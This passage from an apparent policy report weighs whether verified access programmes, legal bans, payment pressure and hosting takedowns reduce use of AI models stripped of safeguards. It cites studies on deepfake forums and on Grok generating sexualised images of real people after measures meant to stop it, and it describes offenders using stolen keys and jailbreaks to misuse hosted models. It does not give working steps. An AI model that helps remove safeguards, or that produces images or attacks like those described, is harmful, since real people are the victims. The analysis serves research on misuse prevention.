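Neither company gives an exact number of members. OpenAI was expanding its programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief US, but those figures are the planned size, not the number who had passed the checks. Anthropic gives no figure, but it blames high demand for delays in reviewing applications for Red Team Access.

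### Who is left out

The rules exclude some people with lawful work to do. Independent testers can't get Red Team Access because Anthropic accepts only organisations. A new testing firm may have to wait until it has been registered for a year. Free-plan users can't apply, and Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or temporary paper IDs as proof of identity.

Security firms also need separate approval to use the looser safeguards for client work. They can't yet get this approval for products that let customers write their own prompts.

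In an October 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic listed further factors that could lead it to turn an organisation down: the laws of the country where the organisation operates, the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access, and whether the organisation's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. A legitimate defender may thus have no route to approval because of where it operates. Open-weight models have no such rules, and many of the people excluded by verification have the skill to run them.

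OpenAI's terms may also discourage small companies. According to OpenAI, a company must cover OpenAI's costs if someone brings a claim because the company's access was used in breach of the rules, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a three-person firm.

Verification would have solved only part of Hugging Face's problem. Defense Access covers responding to attacks, so a verified company could now expect fewer refusals. But it would need to apply in advance, since even a two-day wait is long during a break-in, and approved users are still sometimes blocked by mistake. Anthropic also normally stores members' data to monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. A company that wants to keep evidence of an attack in-house, as Hugging Face did, would still have a reason to use a downloadable model, even if the verified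 service never refused its requests.

### Do verified users give up unsafeguarded models?

No published data show whether the programmes reduce use of unsafeguarded models. Demand for the programmes shows that professionals want fewer refusals, but an applicant may previously have used an unsafeguarded model, an ordinary open-weight one, a competitor's service or no AI at all. Only applicants who already used an unsafeguarded model could give it up. Approving the others could still benefit them, and might keep some from turning to an unsafeguarded model later, but it wouldn't reduce current use of such models.

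Members who had used an unsafeguarded model might still keep it, because it costs little once set up and remains useful for confidential files or tasks outside their level of access. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, for instance, leaves the company's safeguards on biology and other subjects unchanged. Similarly, in the household trial, most people who watched the free channels continued to pirate films.

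Either company could find out by asking applicants which models they use, then asking again a few months after the decision. For a fair comparison, Anthropic could review qualified applicants on the Red Team Access waiting list in random order. The firms still waiting would show what the approved firms would have done without access, and the difference in their use of unsafeguarded models would be the displacement, which nobody has yet measured. Comparing approved firms with rejected ones would be misleading, because they differ in size, experience and the kind of work they do.

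## Have legal restrictions reduced the use of harmful AI tools?

There is no good evidence yet that a legal restriction has reduced the overall use of harmful AI tools. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few restrictions, and in those cases many people got around the block or use grew on other sites. Most actions also target one supplier at a time, as when German police closed the video piracy site kino.to.

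### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. ChatGPT is a safeguarded service, so the case shows how people evade a block but not what happens when a government bans a harmful tool.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the public GitHub activity of about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software. The effect then disappeared. The researchers tested four measures of activity on two groups of programmers, and this early drop was the only clear result among the eight.

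Kreitmeir and Raschky's revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), did not reproduce the finding. It used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and measured output differently, and it found no significant effect on Italian programmers' output as a whole. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. That increase is uncertain after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Another study of the block, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity.

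The results on programmers' output are too inconsistent to show how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. The evidence that people tried to get around the block is more consistent. On Google's index of search interest, which runs from 0 to 100, Italian searches about VPNs rose by an estimated 52 points on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, barely changed through ordinary entry points but rose by roughly 10% through unlisted ones, which are harder to block. People who search for a VPN don't necessarily install one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use.

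Longer bans may not stop people either. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in 15,299 research papers. After adjusting for field and date, it found that these signs were 2.2 percentage points more common in papers from countries without legal access. In a smaller sample of 2,220 papers, they were less common in papers from those countries, but the difference could have been due to chance. The results suggest that researchers there used ChatGPT despite the bans, but it is unclear whether they used it more than researchers elsewhere.

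Italy blocked only one supplier. GitHub's coding assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Italian programmers could therefore switch to another assistant or use a VPN to reach the blocked one, which worked as well as before.

### How much use survives a block

American age-verification laws provide a better measure of how much use a block prevents, although they concern pornography, not AI. Since January 2023, 25 states have required pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked all visitors from most of those states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws.

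*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states with and without age-verification laws. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. Google also estimates users' locations from their internet connections, so someone using a VPN may appear to be in another state.

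Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people, whose devices recorded visits whether or not they used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornographic sites, they estimated the following:

| What happened after the restrictions | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
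| Continued on restricted sites, through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws therefore affected only half of the use. About three-fifths of that half continued through VPNs, and the rest split evenly between moving to other sites and stopping. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. If every popular site had complied and people had responded in the same proportions, roughly 20 to 40 of the 100 hours would have stopped, depending on what happened to the hours that could no longer move to a popular rival. On these figures, reaching every popular site might have made the reduction two to four times as large, but most of the use would still have continued.

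The panel included only adults, so it can't show how the laws affected the teenagers they were meant to protect. It also missed private browsing. For AI, the VPN share may understate how many people would get around restrictions, because someone with a model on their own computer can use it without visiting a website that authorities could block.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, a website where people shared and learned to make sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images and videos of real people), started because of an earlier restriction. Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018, and many members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The site had opened within about a week of the ban.

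On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images when notified. A week later, MrDeepfakes closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the law.

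Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three forums that remained: 4chan and two that they chose not to name. As in the Irish e-book study, they built a comparison for each deepfake section, here from the same forum's sections for other pornography. These are the gaps that opened over the 23 weeks after 28 April:

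| Forum section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | +17, could be chance | – |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | −65, could be chance | – |
| 4chan, sexual requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis on unaffected sections, much as the study of the French warnings law had. The deepfake section on forum A diverged more than any of the 26 others. On 4chan, the deepfake requests also diverged the most, but with only nine other sections to compare, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

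In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked someone to make a sexual deepfake. Users often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. Forum A, by contrast, allowed only deepfakes of adults with some public profile.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved deepfake activity around without reducing it. Judging by their numbers, though, migration from MrDeepfakes explains only part of the growth. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week if spread over its seven years. The increase on forum A alone was more than five times that weekly rate. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, and people who had only watched there may have begun posting elsewhere. But deepfakes were probably also spreading for other reasons.

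Better and cheaper image generators could also explain the increase. They would increase deepfake posts without increasing posts of ordinary pornography, so in the comparison their effect would look like an effect of the law and the closure. Activity on forum A also began to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. That was when British rules required websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content, so users may have been reacting to those rules or anticipating the American ones. An incident took 4chan offline for 11 days just before the vote. On forum B, some users may have begun tagging posts "AI-generated" that they would previously have tagged "Celebrities".

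The study is therefore good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse on the remaining forums, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure increased it. It can't show how total activity changed, because it doesn't subtract the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. It also counts only people who post, so if many viewers never found another site, fewer people may have seen the images even though more people were making them.

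The study also did not test the part of the Act that could reach many suppliers. That part gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing images, but the study's data end in September 2025. Up to then, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on any of the three forums. They observed only the closure of one supplier, which had fewer posts and contributors than the deepfake sections of the two unnamed forums, and a threat that nobody had yet carried out.

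### Banning the tools as well as the images

The Take It Down Act punishes publication, so it doesn't stop someone from making a sexual image of a classmate and keeping it. The European Union and Britain have taken steps to ban "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. A ban would restrict making the images as well as distributing them, if governments can enforce it against sites run from other countries.

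App stores can act faster than legislators. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps after press coverage. Most phone owners get their apps from one of these two companies' stores, so such a removal affects many suppliers at once. It doesn't affect websites, which don't need a store's approval, and it is unclear how many users moved to them. Britain's experience with piracy suggests that blocking many sites together might work better than blocking one, but researchers would need data on visits to nudify sites before and after a ban to find out.

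### Payment companies and Civitai

Card companies can pressure many suppliers at once because most commercial websites depend on them. Their most important target in AI so far has been Civitai, a website where people share altered image models and the pictures they make with them. Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

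Civitai also let users pay each other to make content. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323, or 7%, asked for content depicting a real person. The 323 requests came from a smaller group of users than the other requests did. Some of them asked for explicit content, which the site's rules prohibited. The rules thus failed to stop users from publicly offering to pay for prohibited content on the site.

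Civitai's payment company then intervened, and the site stopped taking cards on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships. That month the site also banned all models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, so it is impossible to say how much legislation contributed.

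The ban removed the main public source of these models. Hawkins and colleagues had counted nearly 35,000, mostly on Civitai. But users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the site first warned of changes, and Civitai gave creators a short period before deleting their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users downloaded models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

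Those 5,000 models are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. If no others survived in public, the ban made most of these models much harder to find. But the number of images people make could have fallen by far less than six-sevenths, because archivists probably saved the popular models first, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

Many Civitai users also moved to a rival site. In July 2025, that site temporarily restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies had put pressure on at least two suppliers within a few months, which the closure of MrDeepfakes could not do. Such pressure works best on sites that need to sell something, though, and Hugging Face let people download the rescued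 models for free.

Payment companies may also restrict far more than a law would. The rival's restrictions covered pornography in general, most of which is lawful when it depicts nobody real. Like over-refusal, they restricted lawful uses, which gave people who wanted lawful material a reason to run an image model at home, where no payment company or website could stop them from also making sexual images of real people.

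### What hosting sites do, and what the law asks of them

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that Hugging Face prohibits sexual material made without consent but relies largely on reports and moderation to enforce the rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts the company's hosting of the rescued Civitai models with an article in which its executives had called for an end to deepfake pornography. A year later, in July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that tools for making sexual deepfakes were still available on Hugging Face, where users could also compare and improve them, according to Engadget.

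These rules apply to models based on their purpose. A general chatbot that no longer refuses anything is harder to classify because people also use such models for lawful purposes. Hosting one might not break any rule, even if some of its users commit fraud.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models mainly through the companies that develop them. Developers who publish a model openly are exempt from some duties to document it, unless the model is so capable that the Act treats it as a "systemic risk". In that case they must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties give large developers a reason to build in safeguards, but they can't prevent other people from removing the safeguards after the model is published.

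People who remove a model's safeguards largely fall outside these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who alters a model generally counts as its new developer only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and removing refusals takes far less. The law would also have to deal with many people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face that had published original models without safeguards, and the 22 most active accounts had published only 31% of those models.

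Rules in one country may not apply to the original developers either. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uploads in 10a Labs's data in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since been between 43% and 51%. If American law discouraged American companies from publishing open weights, people could still remove safeguards from Chinese models, unless China imposed similar limits or hosting sites refused to carry those models.

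### Do copies outlast the original?

10a Labs argues that removing an unsafeguarded model from a hosting site does little, because other people have usually repackaged it by then. Each original has an average of 2.4 such copies, which stay online under other accounts after the original is removed. One account's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

Copies make a model harder for moderators to remove completely. Suppose a hosting site has a 90% chance of finding each version of a model. Its chance of removing the original and two copies is 0.9³, or 73%. With nine copies, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The real chances could be higher, since finding one copy often leads to the others, or lower, since people can rename a copy or upload it again.

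The company inferred this persistence from the number of copies and didn't track models after removal. The average also hides differences between models. Excluding the account with 192 originals, there are about 1.9 copies per original, and some originals may have none. Removing a model that nobody has copied could make it unavailable to anyone who hasn't already downloaded it.

The same data suggest that targeting the three accounts that made just over half of the copies would be more effective than targeting the original publishers. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, since 10a Labs collected its data. The report doesn't explain whether the site removed the account or its owner deleted it. It says the copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count how many of them can still be found.

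A hosting site could go further and remove all known versions on the same day. This would resemble the closure of Megaupload more than that of kino.to, because the files themselves would disappear. It would not affect the one-third of unsafeguarded models that Lin and colleagues found on other sites, or the copies on people's own computers. The effect would also depend heavily on how much warning users received. Civitai's users had organised their archive before the site deleted anything, and a sudden removal would have left them less time to save the models.

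## Does the piracy comparison hold, and would fewer users mean less harm?

The piracy comparison holds reasonably well for people who want lawful help from an AI model, but it fails for people who want to do harm, because a safeguarded service has to refuse them. Easier access to safeguarded models could therefore draw many users away from unsafeguarded ones and still prevent very little harm. How much it prevents depends mainly on how much of the harm comes from casual offenders and how many of them would give up a model that never refuses.

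### How AI misuse differs from piracy

A film is the same whether someone streams it or pirates it, so licensing can in principle close the gap between what legal services offer and what people want, as it nearly did for music. An AI company can close part of that gap by correcting over-refusals and allowing adult fiction. But it can't help with fraud or undress a stranger in a photograph without causing the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent.

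The cost of piracy is spread fairly evenly over downloads, while an AI user may harm anywhere from nobody to thousands of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single French-speaking hacker who used its Claude models against 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker broke into at least 14 of them and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. These attacks would have happened even if thousands of harmless users, such as novelists, had switched services.

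Everyone who downloads a pirated film is doing what the studio wants to stop, but most people who use open-weight models are probably doing nothing wrong. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 altered versions of two popular families of image models. About 14% depicted real people, and 4% openly advertised sexual content. The 4% figure is probably too low, since creators had reason to hide a sexual purpose. Nobody has a comparable figure for unsafeguarded language models, but their main visible uses, general chat and role-play, are mostly lawful too.

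A downloaded model is also harder to take out of use than a supply of pirated films. Viewers need a source for each new film, but a downloaded model will still work on new requests after every site that offered it has closed. The saved copy will fall further behind with each new release, which may draw programmers back to hosted services, but perhaps not role-players, who often choose weaker models anyway.

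Some kinds of misuse don't become less harmful as a model ages. Defenders gradually fix the weaknesses that an old model can exploit, but a fake nude of a classmate does as much damage whether an old or new model made it. And as long as developers keep publishing open-weight models, people will have newer ones to alter.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people who use unsafeguarded models, 60,000 never ask for anything that a safeguarded service would refuse. They use these models because they are cheap, private or already on their computers. Another 38,000 want lawful things that services refuse, such as explicit fiction or help testing their own network, and the remaining 2,000 cause all the harm.

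Suppose a cheaper and easier safeguarded service persuades 30% of the first group, 5% of the second and 1% of the offenders to give up their unsafeguarded models. The number who switch is

(60,000 × 0.30) + (38,000 × 0.05) + (2,000 × 0.01) = 18,000 + 1,900 + 20 = 19,920.

The number of users falls by about 20%. If all 2,000 offenders do equal harm, and the 20 who switch to the service do no more harm after that, harm falls by 1%.

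Now suppose that 1,800 of the offenders are casual and 200 are committed, and that each group causes half the harm. A casual offender might make one fake nude because the tool was at hand, while a committed one might run frauds for a living. If 20% of the casual offenders switch, and still only 1% of the committed ones, then

fall in harm = (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 10.5%.

The number of users falls by 20.3%, almost the same as before. The two cases would look the same in a survey that counted users, although the second prevents ten times as much harm.

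More generally,

fall in harm = h × s + (1 − h) × t,

where h is the casual offenders' share of the harm, s is the share of them who switch, and t is the share of committed offenders who switch. The 98,000 people who do no harm don't appear in the equation at all. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumptions | Fall in users | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| All offenders do equal harm and 1% switch | 19.9% | 1.0% |
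| The same, but 60% of the first group switch instead of 30% | 37.9% | 1.0% |
| Casual offenders cause half the harm and 20% of them switch | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Casual offenders cause half the harm and 5% of them switch | 20.0% | 3.0% |
| Casual offenders cause a tenth of the harm and 20% of them switch | 20.3% | 2.9% |

Harm would fall a lot only if casual offenders cause much of it and many of them switch to safeguarded models. The second condition is more doubtful, because these people already have a model that does what they want. To switch, they would have to care so little about the harmful requests that they didn't bother to keep that model. Kireyev found in conversation logs that refusals do make some people give up. But in the household trial, nearly everyone who took up the free film channels kept using BitTorrent.

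The example counts only existing users, so it leaves out people who never install an unsafeguarded model because a mainstream service satisfies them. They won't have one installed if they are later tempted to misuse it, but this effect could take years to appear.

### How much of the harm comes from a few people?

The best evidence concerns sexual images that Grok made on X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which it produced an image. An AI model flagged those in which Grok seemed to have sexualised a real person on request, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person pictured.

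| Users | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 44% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56% |
| Of these, the nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% |

These 839 users were 4.2% of everyone who had asked Grok for an image. If the 44% with only one case are the casual offenders, their share is close to the half in the worked example. But 44% is probably too high, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so someone who made 20 such images might appear once and look like a casual user. On the other hand, X had already limited the feature to paying users, which may have driven away many casual offenders before the study began.

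Data from before that restriction suggest wider participation. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 images that Grok made in the last week of December 2025 and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images, an average of 2.4 each. Bouchaud doesn't report how many of these users requested images of people in minimal clothing, so a small group could still have requested a large share of those images.

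Harm from hacking probably depends more on a few people. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most had used Claude for preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for all the accounts.

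The scores rate how concerning each account's use of AI was, including its potential effects, so they don't show each account's share of the actual damage. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 may not be representative. Still, someone who never enters a network usually does less damage than someone who moves freely through it. If casual offenders cause only a tenth of the harm from hacking, the fall in the example shrinks from 10.5% to 2.9%. Drawing casual offenders to safeguarded AI therefore looks more useful against fake sexual images than against serious computer crime.

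### What can detection and bans achieve?

When offenders switch from a model at home to a safeguarded service, its provider gains a chance to notice them that nobody had before. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites that looked independent to one account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. The agency had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience. If the agency had used its own model, no AI provider would have had records connecting the articles.

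Providers can also use what they learn from one offender to find others. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic changed its detection systems to look for the behaviour they found among the riskiest accounts.

Judging roughly from the Grok figures, X would have prevented 687 cases, or 45% of the total, if it had banned each of the 839 users immediately after their first confirmed case. The other 839 cases were first offences, which only a refusal could have stopped. Banning just the nine most active users after their first cases would have prevented 300 cases, or about 20%. These figures assume that X detected every case instantly and that nobody returned under another name. They could be higher in a full record of Grok's conversations, which would include more repeat offences. Fontana and colleagues conclude that targeted restrictions could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

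Some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban by one provider may therefore interrupt only part of an operation.

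Stolen access can also hide who is responsible for misuse. The French-speaking hacker ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Anthropic also describes resellers who sell access through stolen keys and replace each key when it runs out. Its monitoring can miss offenders with ordinary accounts too. Anthropic identified a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after outside investigators sent a tip.

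That case also shows that a refusal can keep a determined user from producing the most dangerous version of a story without stopping the propaganda. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

Looking for unusually heavy use won't catch everyone who misuses a model either. Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest accounts were not always the most active and often looked ordinary. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the rise is not evidence that bans were discouraging serious misuse.

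Free access makes bans easier to evade. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the research organisation CIR of 1,625 abusive requests to Grok in a single hour, points out that paying users are easier to identify and find it harder to return after a ban. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts in that sample were opened in 2025, although CIR could not show that they replaced banned accounts. Verifying users would make bans harder to evade, but it would attract fewer people from unsafeguarded models than a free service that asks for no identification.

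Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell hosted models, have published reports describing offenders they caught. Anthropic warns that its cases are notable rather than typical examples of misuse. Neither company has published data on how many offenders it misses or what banned users do next. Some may give up, but others may install an unsafeguarded model, and the ban would then push them to the kind of model that the hosted service had kept them from using.

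### Would fewer people maintain unsafeguarded models?

If many users switched to safeguarded AI, fewer people might alter, test and share models without safeguards, and the remaining users would have worse models to choose from. This could reduce harm even if none of the people who use these models to cause harm switched.

A small group supplies a large share of altered image models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded the 34,439 variants that depicted celebrities, and one person had uploaded 975 of them. Half the uploaders had shared only one variant each, so the other half supplied about 96% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could slow the supply by banning the most active uploaders.

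Experienced members also bring in new ones. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a small number of regular image makers on 4chan who encourage more requests for fake nudes and train other people to make them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 282,154 posts on the same site and found that about 1.3% gave instructions or guidance. If some experienced members lost interest, newcomers would have fewer teachers.

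But the people who maintain these models are probably the least likely to leave for a mainstream service, and most don't seem to depend on a large paying audience. Tips for all the celebrity variants came to only about $1,500, so losing customers would cost their creators almost nothing. Losing attention might matter more to them, and some image makers on 4chan use free pictures to advertise paid work.

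With automation, even a very small community could keep supplying unsafeguarded models. Lin and colleagues found that people often use ready-made scripts to create them, and three accounts made just over half of the copies that 10a Labs counted. If a handful of people can alter each new open-weight model within days of its release, a 20% fall in users probably wouldn't cause a shortage.

Lawful users who switch to safeguarded AI could help reduce harm indirectly. Hosting sites are reluctant to remove general-purpose models that many people use legitimately. If those people had a good alternative, a site could restrict such models without inconveniencing them as much. No study has tested whether hosting sites would do so.

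### Could easier access increase misuse?

If more offenders used hosted services, more would try to jailbreak them. Providers often fix the weaknesses that allow jailbreaks within days, but a leading commercial model is usually more capable than one that runs at home, so each successful jailbreak may do more damage.

Suppose a service lets through one harmful request in ten, and each answer allows five times as much damage as an answer from the offender's old model. An offender who switches to the service does half as much harm as before (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). If the service lets through three requests in ten, the same offender does 50% more harm (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). Moving offenders to a safeguarded service reduces harm only if its safeguards improve at least as fast as its ability to do damage.

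Safeguards can fail for a long time. All of Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases came more than a month after X announced measures to stop Grok's public account from making intimate images of people. On 4chan, people who make fake sexual images already use mainstream tools when they can. Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions in *It Takes a Forum*, slightly more than the open-weight Stable Diffusion.

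A capable, easily accessible tool can also create misuse that would not otherwise have happened. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, most of which would probably not have been made otherwise. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images in late December but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X had limited the feature to paying users and apparently added some safeguards. Many casual offenders evidently stopped making such images in public, though not necessarily in private.

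Easy access doesn't have to produce this result. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool, which had stronger safeguards, attracted far less visible abuse. That comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since abuse is harder to see on tools that don't publish images automatically, as Grok did.

In the worked example, new offenders could cancel the benefit. Each of the 1,800 casual offenders causes 1/3,600 of the original harm. If the safeguards stop half of all harmful requests, and the answers are no more damaging than before, harm falls by 5.25% instead of 10.5%. About 380 newcomers, each making as many harmful requests as a casual offender, would then bring harm back to its original level. If the safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests, it would take about 3,400 newcomers. A service popular enough to draw 20,000 people away from unsafeguarded models would also reach many people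 who had never used one, and 380 of them might easily be willing to misuse it.
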